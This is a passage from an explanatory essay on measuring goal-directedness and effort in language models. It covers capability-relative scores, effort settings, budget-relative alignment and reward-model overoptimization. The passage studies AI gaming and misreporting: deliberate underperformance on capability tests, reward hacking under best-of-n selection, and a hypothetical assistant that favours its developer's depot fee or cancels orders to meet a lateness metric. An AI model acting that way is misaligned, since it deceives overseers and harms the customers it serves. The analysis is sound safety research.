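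But it is hard to say how much comparison is enough. Ruoss and colleagues' network compares moves by scoring them all and picking the highest. They also trained smaller networks to name a move directly, without scoring the alternatives separately. It would be odd if this difference in output decided whether a network was trying to win. Requiring comparison also seems too strict for people. An experienced driver who brakes for a child may not compare braking with anything else, but is certainly trying not to hit the child.

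The opposing view is that a policy that succeeds flexibly in changed circumstances is trying, even if the comparing was done during training, as the driver's was during practice. This fits Kosoy's measure, which also gives credit for work done beforehand. It also fits the shop's needs, since a planner that finds good tours around any closed road is useful whether or not it searches.

This view has to specify which changes a system must cope with, since a chess network handles new positions very well but can't adjust at all to a new rule about stalemate. Two systems that have passed the same tests can also differ on the next one, and understanding their internal workings may be the only way to predict this. The most defensible version treats trying as a matter of degree, so that the more kinds of change a system adjusts to, the stronger the case that it is pursuing the goal.

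Requiring an agent to compare options when it acts in order to count as trying has a serious drawback for alignment. Suppose the developer of the van's assistant runs a slow planner that counts the developer's depot fee as a benefit on millions of past mornings, then trains a single-pass network to copy the planner's tours. The finished assistant may contain no representation of the fee and compare nothing when it proposes a tour, but it still sends the van to the developer's depot more often than the shop would want.

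A devaluation test could also miss the fee's influence on the network. If the developer abolished the fee, a planner that searched for profitable tours would stop favoring the depot, while the trained network would keep sending vans there out of habit. The test would correctly show that the network isn't responding to the fee now. The shop would have to examine how the developer trained the network to discover that the fee had shaped its habits.

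## Measuring effort relative to capability

Devaluation and blocked routes can show whether a system's behavior follows a goal, but not how much of its ability the system uses to pursue that goal. A shop that suspects its assistant of not using its full ability can't find out from the quality of the tours either, because quality depends on both ability and effort. A weak assistant that uses all its ability may propose a 110-minute tour. A stronger one may propose a 95-minute tour, which is more useful to the shop, after skipping work that would have shortened it to 80 minutes.

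### A score between random and full ability

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a measure by Tom Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate the two. It first estimates what an agent is capable of, and then compares this with what the agent achieves. The score, which Everitt and colleagues call *goal-directedness*, is

$$\frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

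Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the agent's average return, which measures how well it achieves the goal in question. $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return from acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the return the agent would get if it used its abilities fully. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it uses its abilities fully.

Suppose a random tour takes 140 minutes. If each minute counts as −1, the stronger assistant scores (−95 + 140)/(−80 + 140) = 45/60 = 0.75. The weaker one scores 30/30 = 1 because its 110-minute tour is the best it can do.

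The score is unreliable for agents with little relevant ability. If an assistant's best tour takes 138 minutes, a difference of one minute in its actual tour changes the score by 0.5. If its best tour is no better than a random one, the formula divides zero by zero.

$R_{\text{full}}$ is hard to determine because nobody can observe an agent's full ability directly. Everitt and colleagues break a task into parts, test the agent on each part separately, and calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every part as well as it did in those tests.

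### Stacking blocks

They applied this method to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using a text-based world with three, four or five blocks and 30 random seeds per setting. There were four main tasks:

- *Information gathering:* build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height. The model can measure any block as often as it likes, but every reading contains some random error.
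- *Cognitive effort:* divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
- *Plan and execute:* do the same, and then build the towers.
- *Combined:* measure the blocks, choose a division and build the towers.

With blocks of 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 centimeters, the best division leaves the tallest block on its own, so the shorter tower is 9.35 centimeters high. The number of possible divisions rises from three with three blocks to 15 with five.

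To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$ for the combined task, the researchers simulated an agent with the model's own weaknesses. The simulated agent's height estimates were as inaccurate as the model's were when it only had to estimate heights. The agent considered as many divisions as the model had managed to list, made the model's typical errors in comparing them, and then made its typical building mistakes. A model that was bad at listing divisions therefore lost no points for overlooking the best one.

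No model scored 1 on information gathering or the combined task, though several did on cognitive effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest overall. No model performed perfectly on the plan-and-execute task, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built towers about as well as they had in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect builders in isolation but did no better than the others on the larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This is some evidence that the score measures a general property of a model, although every task involved blocks.

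The clearest sign that the models weren't using their full ability was how few readings they took. Averaging four readings halves the typical error, and there was no penalty for taking more. But the models took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once and built a suboptimal pair of towers.

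Models often do worse in longer conversations, which could have produced the same pattern. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organize the work themselves, so length does not explain most of the shortfall. (Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.)

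### Telling a model to try harder

If a model isn't using its full abilities, encouragement might help. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the information-gathering task, and it did better, especially with five blocks. It did worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed far below the level its abilities allowed.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that discouraging messages affect models more reliably than encouraging ones. They added short messages before more than 1,300 varied tasks and gave them to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some messages promised $1,000 or threatened a loss of money, and others called the task meaningless or the effort futile. The discouraging messages consistently lowered effort, performance and answer length. The encouraging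 ones sometimes raised effort and less often improved performance, and their effects differed greatly between models.

These results are weaker evidence about trying than they may seem. Nahum and colleagues measured effort by counting tokens and by having a language model rate each answer, so they did not measure effort relative to each model's full ability. Telling a model that there is no point in trying hard also gives it information about what the user wants. A model that then answers briefly may be doing as the user wishes, as an intent-aligned assistant should.

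### When a low score is not a lack of effort

The capability-relative score is accurate only if the separate tests reveal everything a model can do. Suppose the van's assistant also coasts in these tests, so we estimate its best tour at 80 minutes when it could find one of 70. We would then give it a score of 0.75, when its true score is 45/70, or about 0.64. A model that deliberately underperformed in the tests would inflate its score in the same way.

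Everitt and colleagues assume that models come closer to their full ability on small tasks than on large ones, because small tasks need less motivation. They argue that the results support this, because otherwise the models would have scored 1 or conversation length would have explained the shortfall. This makes it plausible that the models tried harder on the small tasks, but it does not show that they tried as hard as they could. The score could also exceed 1 if a large task brought out more ability than the small ones, for example by giving the model time to notice an earlier mistake.

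A model also has to understand how the parts fit together. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right general idea. However, on every task that required dividing the blocks into two towers, the researchers had to add a hint before all the models reliably understood that their first division might not be the best. It is debatable whether failing to question a first guess shows a lack of skill or effort, and the score depends on the answer. By adding the hint, the researchers treated it as a gap in understanding that they should fill.

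Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five frontier models choose successive batches of experiments, such as which protein variants to test next. The models mentioned exploration in their written reasoning 92% of the time, but they chose candidates close to those they had already seen and avoided the ones they could have learned most about. Removing the record of earlier results from the prompt restored exploration. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models sincerely intend to explore but lack the competence to do it when the prompt includes that record. The conclusion about sincerity relies on another language model's reading of the models' reasoning.

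If that is right, a model tested without the record would show an ability that it loses once the record appears, and the capability-relative score would count this loss as a lack of effort. Testing the parts within one long conversation, as Everitt and colleagues did with the Gemini models, should catch some such cases, but only if the conversation contains whatever interferes with the ability.

Counting measurements can also mislead when their number is limited. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models 60 noisy measurements each to find the best of 160,000 simulated candidates. Measuring a promising candidate again makes its value more certain but uses up a chance to try a new one. On an artificial set of candidates, simple scripted strategies used 24% to 38% of their measurements on repeats. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94%, GPT-6.1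 Sol used 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%. All five models found a worse final candidate than the simplest scripted strategy did.

The three models with the most repeats apparently repeated measurements because they could not think of promising new candidates, so it would be wrong to say they tried hardest. On data from a real protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tested on average only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates in the whole campaign. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, the models repeated fewer measurements and chose much better candidates at the end.

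Finally, the score covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, which conflicts with stacking blocks precisely. If training has in effect attached a penalty to every token, the model may stop measuring once the benefit of another reading is smaller than the penalty for the tokens it takes. It then scores below 1 even though it wasted nothing by its own standard. The shop can still use the score to see how much of the assistant's ability it is getting, but not to find out what other goals the assistant may have.

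### Models that think before they answer

The eight models could write out some reasoning before each action, but Everitt and colleagues left out *thinking models*, which are trained to reason at length before answering. No later study seems to have computed the score for thinking models.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B could find its way through grids with walls. They compared its moves with the best possible moves, not with the best it was able to make. It made more mistakes as the grids grew larger and more maze-like, which would happen whether the harder grids exceeded its ability or it tried less hard on them.

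Probes trained on the model's activations recovered a coarse map of where the model represented itself and the goal. Its moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some wrong moves may have been sensible attempts based on poor information. Others look more like distraction. In grids where a key had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it toward the key.

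There are also signs that a model set to think harder still often fails to look up the information it needs. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 could use tools to look up the data it needed for 104 tasks from the KramaBench benchmark. It answered 89% of them without using a tool at its default setting and 78% when set to think hard. At the higher setting, it was right 49% of the time when it used a tool and 20% when it did not. These figures suggest that it left some of its ability unused, but it chose when to use the tools, so the tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

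### How well a goal predicts behavior

An earlier measure avoids the problem of estimating ability by leaving ability out. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number by measuring how well a goal predicts what a system does. They need to predict the behavior of agents that pursue a goal imperfectly, so they use a policy that favors better actions without always choosing the best:

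$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ represents the degree of optimization. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the policy concentrates on the best one. When $\beta$ is positive, bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 per minute of driving, a tour 5 minutes longer than the best is 61% as likely as the best, and a tour 30 minutes longer is 5% as likely.

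Among all policies that achieve the same expected utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. Randomness in this sense is called entropy, and MacDermott and colleagues call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. For a single decision among $n$ actions it is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

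where $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy. The first logarithm is higher the better $\pi_\beta$ predicts what the agent does, and the second is the result of guessing at random. For a series of decisions, the differences add up.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Finding the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, and the mouse goes the right way 80% of the time. The best prediction uses $\beta = \log 2$, which gives the mouse an 80% probability of going toward the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's choice is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative $\beta$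 predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behavior a negative score.

Like Kosoy's measure, this one gives less credit for easy goals. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because success was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. To rule out contrived goals, they have the observer choose in advance which outcomes a goal may concern, rather than penalizing complexity as Kosoy does. These outcomes should not include the agent's own actions.

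The measure can't distinguish skill from effort. Suppose two assistants each choose between two tours every morning, and both pick the faster one 80% of the time. The first always examines the tours as carefully as it can, so 80% is its limit. The second could always identify the faster tour, but it checks on only 60% of mornings and guesses on the rest, so it is right 60% + 20% = 80% of the time. Both score 0.19, like the mouse. The capability-relative score is 0.3/0.3 = 1 for the first assistant and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the second, which is the share of mornings on which it checks.

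Rajcic and Søgaard raise this objection in general terms, arguing that MacDermott and colleagues' definition conflates aiming at a goal with being able to reach it. They think taking capabilities into account, as Everitt and colleagues do, could help in theory. But they doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because someone must still decide how to describe the goal. For example, a mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or something to eat.

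### The price of leaving a default

The same exponential formula appears in research on bounded rationality, where Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, among others, interpreted $\beta$ as a limit on an agent's resources. On this reading the agent starts with a default policy $\pi_0$, which it would follow without thinking, and pays for every departure from it. It chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

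$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far the agent's policy departs from its default, and $1/\beta$ is the penalty per unit of departure. The solution is to choose each action with probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\exp(\beta\, U(a))$. If the default gives every action the same probability, this is the policy MacDermott and colleagues use.

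Suppose an assistant picks either of two tours with equal probability by default. The faster tour has a value of 1 and the slower one has a value of −1. $\beta$ is again $\log 2$, so the penalty is about 1.44 per unit of departure from the default.

| Chance of picking the faster tour | Expected utility | Departure from default | Utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 | **0.32** |
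| 90% | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |

When computation reduces the payoff at this rate, the assistant does best by being right 80% of the time. Choosing perfectly would take so much computation that it would use up everything the assistant gained. An assistant that makes mistakes may therefore be optimal once we count the computation needed to avoid them, much as in the theory of metareasoning.

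However, an assistant's behavior can give the same $\beta$ whether it is limited by a slow processor or by a provider that charges heavily for computing. The departure from the default is also a poor guide to how much computing an agent did. An agent that reads its tour from a stored table departs far from random choice with almost no computing, while one that searches for a long time may end up confirming the default.

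The default can matter as much as $\beta$. Suppose that, out of habit, the assistant picks the slower tour 90% of the time by default, perhaps because that tour uses the first depot on its list. With $\beta$ still at $\log 2$, it now picks the faster tour about 31% of the time. This is still closer to what the shop wants than its default of 10%. But an observer who assumed that its default was an even choice would estimate $\beta$ at about −0.4 and conclude that the assistant prefers the slower tour.

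## Reasoning models and adjustable thinking time

In the last formula, $1/\beta$ set how heavily an agent was penalized for departing from its default, and an observer could only infer it from behavior. Users of many current language models can set something similar directly, by choosing how much the model should think before it answers. OpenAI and Anthropic call this setting *effort*, with levels up to a maximum. Despite the name, a model on the low setting may still be trying hard, just as a person who has ten seconds to answer a question may try as hard as a person who has an hour.

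### Three ways to use more computation

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Each token takes a roughly similar amount of computation, so a model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning uses about ten times as much computation as one that writes 500. The model can also build on what it has written. For example, once the van's assistant has written down the van's weight next to the rules for the bridge, it can much more easily conclude that the van can't cross at 9:40. The computation a trained model uses when it answers is called *test-time compute*.

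A model can also make several attempts. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The majority of three answers is then right about 65% of the time. Extra attempts help much more if the model can recognize a correct answer, since at least one of the three is correct about 94% of the time. Route planning is closer to this case, because the length of a tour is easy to check. But repeating the attempt doesn't help if the assistant starts with the same depot every time.

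Finally, the model can use tools, such as a search engine or a program it writes and runs. A short program can find the best tour of 12 stops almost at once, so a single tool call may do more than thousands of tokens of reasoning. The number of tokens is therefore only a rough measure of the computation that went into an answer.

### What the settings control

OpenAI describes its effort setting as guidance to the model on how much to think. The levels run from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some of them. Within a level, the model still uses fewer tokens on simple tasks. A separate "pro" mode makes the system do more work on an answer at any effort level.

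Claude's effort setting affects the whole response, including visible text and tool use. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and to act without first explaining its plan. It still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at a higher level. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that Claude always thinks when effort is set to maximum and skips thinking for simple tasks when it is set to low.

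By contrast, when one of OpenAI's models reaches a hard limit on output, it stops, sometimes before writing any of its answer, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. Some of Google's older models take a number of tokens instead of a level. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts any number from 128 to 32,768, but Google warns that the model may use more or fewer tokens than requested.

Much about these settings is not public. The developers' guides don't state how many tokens a level stands for, how training taught the models to respond to it, or exactly what OpenAI's pro mode does. Anthropic does say that the effort level changes the prompt Claude receives, so for Claude the setting seems to work at least partly as an instruction. OpenAI and Google tell customers how many reasoning tokens they are paying for, but OpenAI hides the raw reasoning and Google returns only summaries. A shop using such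 a model could find out that its assistant used 4,000 tokens on a tour, but couldn't check directly whether it used them to compare depots.

The same level can also mean different things in different models. Anthropic warns that a given level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5. The UK's AI Security Institute has had to build a conversion between developers' scales into Inspect, its tool for testing models (UK AISI, *Reasoning*).

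### Scores at each level

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs some of them at every effort level. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table, taken from the company's *GPT-6 Astra*, shows the results for the model of that name, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra.

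| Effort level | Score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 97 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 200 |

The first increase, from low to medium, helped most, adding nine points for about 8 million more tokens. The last, from extra high to maximum, added two points for 22 million more. Between high and extra high, the model used 26% more tokens with no visible gain, although the scores are whole numbers, so a difference of less than a point might not show. Artificial Analysis puts the cost of an average task at $1.42 on low and $6.24 on maximum.

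Other models also gain less at the higher levels. Anthropic tells customers that the maximum level makes Claude Opus 4.7 significantly more expensive on most work, for relatively small gains in quality. It also says that Claude Fable 5.2 reaches most of its capability at the high level, and that any gains above that vary by task.

We can't compare two models by the names of their levels. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 57 at its maximum level for $1.01 per task. That is less than GPT-6 Astra cost at low, and the score is 14 points higher. In an earlier version of the index, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on their maximum levels. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000, but it would be strange to conclude from this that Fable tried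 three times as hard.

Published comparisons can also run models at different levels. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI had set its own model to extra high and Fable to maximum. If Anthropic's advice holds for this test, Fable might have done almost as well at a lower level for much less money.

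### The budget allowed and the budget used

An effort level affects how much computation a model may use, but it doesn't determine how much the model does use or how well that computation serves the goal. Suppose the shop allows 10,000 tokens for planning a tour. One assistant compares all four depots, finds the best tour after 2,000 tokens and stops. Another uses all 10,000 but serves the shop less well, because it spends them refining a tour through its developer's depot and never considers the others.

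Leaving part of a budget unused is therefore not in itself evidence of a lack of effort. According to the theory of metareasoning, an agent should stop when no further computation is worth the time it takes. To show that an assistant stopped too early, we would have to make it continue and find that its tours improve enough to justify the extra time.

Even a very short attempt at a hard task can be reasonable. Suppose the shop wants a year's schedule written out in full, with 12 stops a day and 30 tokens per stop. That would take 131,400 tokens, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 can produce at most 128,000 in one response, including reasoning. An assistant that recognizes this would do better to write a program that prints the schedule. Or suppose the shop asks for a tour under 60 minutes when none exists. Once the assistant has proved this, further search is useless. An evaluator who marked both responses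 as failures and saw how few tokens the assistant had used could wrongly conclude that it gave up because the tasks were hard.

A user who chooses a low setting usually wants a fast, cheap answer, and a model that thought for twenty minutes anyway would be ignoring that preference. Under Christiano's definition, an assistant that follows the setting can be fully aligned while using a small fraction of its ability.

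This argument is weaker when the principal didn't choose the level. The company that builds an application often sets it, and the people who use the application may never see it. The default can also change between models. Earlier Claude Opus models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so a physician whose software moved to the new model could get an assistant set one level lower without asking for it. The newer model may still give better answers at the lower level. But as with the provider's computing bill, the assistant may be doing its best within a limit that serves someone else.

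When an assistant has a small thinking budget, what it checks first can reveal more about its aims than how much of the budget it uses. With only 200 tokens to check a tour that carries vaccines, an assistant serving the shop should check that the vaccines will arrive within the hour they can survive before it tries to shorten the drive. Checking things in a poor order doesn't prove bad intentions, as the clumsy assistant that started with the books and the flour shows. But if an assistant first checks whatever affects its developer's fee every morning, its limited budget is no longer a good explanation.

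### Stopping too early and continuing too long

Current models sometimes stop too early. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, when run at low effort with long agent instructions, is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop before the task is complete. It recommends high effort for longer agent tasks. An extra check may use very few tokens, so some of these omissions are probably poor choices even for a user who wants a quick answer.

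A high setting doesn't guarantee thoroughness either. On a test of professional tasks called GDPval-AA v2, GPT-6 Astra took only 24 turns per task at maximum effort. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 45, and both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 took 60. Astra's Elo rating was also about 45 points below its predecessor's, which by the usual formula means judges would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Astra may have stopped before its work was as good as it could have made it. Or it may have worked efficiently and lost points for other reasons, since it used fewer tokens than its rivals on the Intelligence Index and still tied for first place.

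GPT-5.5's results on KramaBench raise a similar doubt. More thinking is a poor substitute for looking up the data, and the model answered most of its tasks without doing so even when set to think hard.

There is also evidence that models sometimes think for too long. Anthropic advises customers that the maximum level can lead Claude Opus 4.7 to overthink some simpler tasks and tasks that require a fixed output format. For Claude Fable 5.2, it recommends reserving the maximum level for measuring the most the model can do and for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter, because the gain over extra high is often small. The advice doesn't include figures on how often either model overthinks.

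In the theory of metareasoning, extra computation can't make an agent's decisions worse on average, ignoring the time and resources it uses, because the agent changes its mind only when it has good reason to. But a real model can reconsider a correct answer and replace it with a wrong one. Suppose its first answer is right 70% of the time, and when it reconsiders, it abandons 10% of its correct answers and corrects 20% of its mistakes. Its accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If it corrected 30% of its mistakes instead, its accuracy would rise to 0.72. A model that reasons itself into errors may be trying as hard as it can, but it is bad at judging its own work.

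### Measuring effort at each level

A model's abilities depend on how much it is allowed to think, so we would have to calculate Everitt and colleagues' capability-relative score separately for each effort level $e$. The formula would then use $R_{\text{actual}}(e)$, the model's average return at that level, and $R_{\text{full}}(e)$, the most it could achieve at that level. We would also have to test the model's individual abilities at level $e$.

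Suppose again that a random tour takes 140 minutes, and that the van's assistant can find an 80-minute tour at its maximum level. The table gives illustrative results.

| Effort level | Tour it proposes | Best tour it could find at this level | Score for this level | Score against the 80-minute tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 110 minutes | 108 minutes | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| High | 95 minutes | 85 minutes | 0.82 | 0.75 |
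| Maximum | 92 minutes | 80 minutes | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The separate scores show that the assistant tries less hard as its level rises. At low, it uses nearly all of its ability, while at maximum it has more ability but wastes a larger share of it. Comparing every tour with the 80-minute one would wrongly suggest that the assistant tries harder at higher levels.

The comparison with 80 minutes is still useful to a shop that didn't choose the effort level. Of the 30 minutes by which the low-effort tour falls short, 28 come from the effort level and only two from the assistant's failure to use what that level allowed, so the shop should complain to whoever chose it.

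Estimating $R_{\text{full}}(e)$ would be harder for a real model. Everitt and colleagues test each part of a task on its own. At a low effort setting, a model might spend 300 tokens on each of four parts when it does them separately, for a total of 1,200, but only 600 on the whole task. The separate tests would then overstate what it can do with 600 tokens, and a model that obeyed the setting would score as if it lacked effort. A fairer test would give the model 600 tokens to divide among the four parts.

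Effort levels are too loose for this purpose, and a hard limit may cut the model off mid-reasoning. Anthropic also offers an advisory token budget for a whole task, meant to help Claude pace itself. A budget the model is told about is closer to the ten seconds the shop gives its assistant, although the researchers would still have to check how many tokens the model used.

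## How alignment depends on the compute budget

A larger budget usually lets an assistant find better tours, but it can also make a helpful assistant harmful, because a program $l$ may produce different policies under different budgets $B$. *Budget-relative alignment* is the view that alignment is a property of the pair $(l, B)$, not of the program alone. For example, the same program may help its principal when it runs for ten seconds and harm it when it runs for an hour, or the reverse.

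### A footpath on the map

The main reason is that programs usually optimize a stand-in for what the principal wants. Suppose the van's assistant rates tours by predicted driving time, using a map that shows a footpath as a road. One tour in 1,000 uses the footpath. Such a tour is predicted to take 60 minutes but takes 200, because the driver has to turn back. The predictions for all other tours are correct, and those tours are equally likely to take any time from 80 to 140 minutes. The assistant draws tours at random and proposes the one with the shortest predicted time.

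| Tours compared | Chance of proposing the footpath | Average predicted time | Average actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 110 minutes | 110 minutes |
| 20 | 2% | 82 minutes | **85 minutes** |
| 100 | 10% | 79 minutes | 92 minutes |
| 1,000 | 63% | 67 minutes | 156 minutes |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 60 minutes | 200 minutes |

The assistant does best when it considers about 20 tours, which takes a fiftieth of a second. When it uses its full ten seconds, it sends the van to the footpath nearly every time. The predicted times keep improving as it searches longer, so a developer who watched only the predictions would see no reason to stop the search sooner.

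### Choosing the best of n answers

Language models face the same problem when a developer uses *best-of-n sampling*. The model writes $n$ answers, and a *reward model*, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the one with the highest score. Selection makes high-scoring answers likelier than they were under the original model. Researchers measure this change by the *KL divergence*, the same departure from a default that appeared in the formula for the price of thinking. For best-of-n they usually put it at

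$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 0.64 for $n = 4$ and 5.91 for $n = 1{,}000$. Each doubling of $n$ doubles the computation but adds only about 0.7 once $n$ is large.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact if the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. For 1,000 random tours out of the van's 1.9 billion, the error is at most about 0.001, provided no two tours have the same score. But if a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the most selection can do is make it always give the preferred answer, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however large $n$ is.

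The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. It labeled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from these labels. The researchers then selected answers with a small model and judged them with the large one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the true quality of the selected answers followed

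$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model that does the selecting. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak comes at $d = 2$, or about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000 answers.

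The simplest kind of random error can't explain this fall. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality is normally distributed and the score adds independent, normally distributed noise, quality still rises with the score on average, but by less than the score does. For quality to fall, either the noise must be of a different kind, such as noise that is occasionally enormous, or the scores must be systematically wrong, as they are with the footpath.

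Training the reward model on more data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 8,192 answers per question. They trained the smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true quality that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before. Their theory suggests letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Since the divergence grows with $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of answers compared, ten times the data would justify comparing at most about ten times as many answers.

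In their theoretical model, harder optimization never lowers expected quality if each answer's score equals its expected true quality given the data. An assistant that knew how often suspiciously short tours depend on map errors would give those tours low scores and could keep searching safely. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a practical version that lowers the scores of answers that look unlike the model's typical ones. In its experiments, quality rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-$n$, but kept improving with $n$ under the cautious method. But the cautious method can also reject an unusual answer that is better.

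True quality can also fall first and rise later. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this pattern *reward grokking* in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They state a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, for any bounded measure of quality. The theorem is too general. Suppose one tour in a million uses a new tunnel that cuts the drive to 50 minutes, and the map shows the tunnel correctly. The assistant does well with 20 tours, proposes the footpath about 99% of the time with 10,000, and nearly always finds the tunnel with ten million, so quality changes direction twice. The shop therefore can't assume that every budget below some threshold is safe and every budget above it is not.

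### Harmless for lack of time

The footpath planner does harm because its map is wrong. A program may instead have a harmful plan available from the start but lack the compute to find it. Suppose the assistant is scored on how few deliveries are late, and it can edit the shop's order list. If it has ten seconds to plan, it only has time to rearrange stops, so it looks safe in every ten-second test. Given an hour, it discovers that it can eliminate late deliveries by canceling the most distant orders.

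Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyze this kind of danger mathematically. One of their examples is an agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Acting at random, it would be unlikely to cause a disaster, because even writing a change that its human colleagues accept takes considerable skill. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes almost any fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe. To prevent this through the objective alone, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

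The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its objective. No real system does this in a complicated world, but the theorem still gives a reason not to treat good behavior from a weak system as evidence that a stronger system with the same objective will behave well.

More computation can also prevent harm. The assistant that spent ten seconds shortening its tour never noticed that the vaccines would spoil. With another ten seconds, it might have compared the two relevant times and changed the route. There is some evidence of this in language models too. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) cites work by Wojciech Zaremba and others in which longer reasoning made models harder to manipulate with adversarial inputs, although the models sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops.

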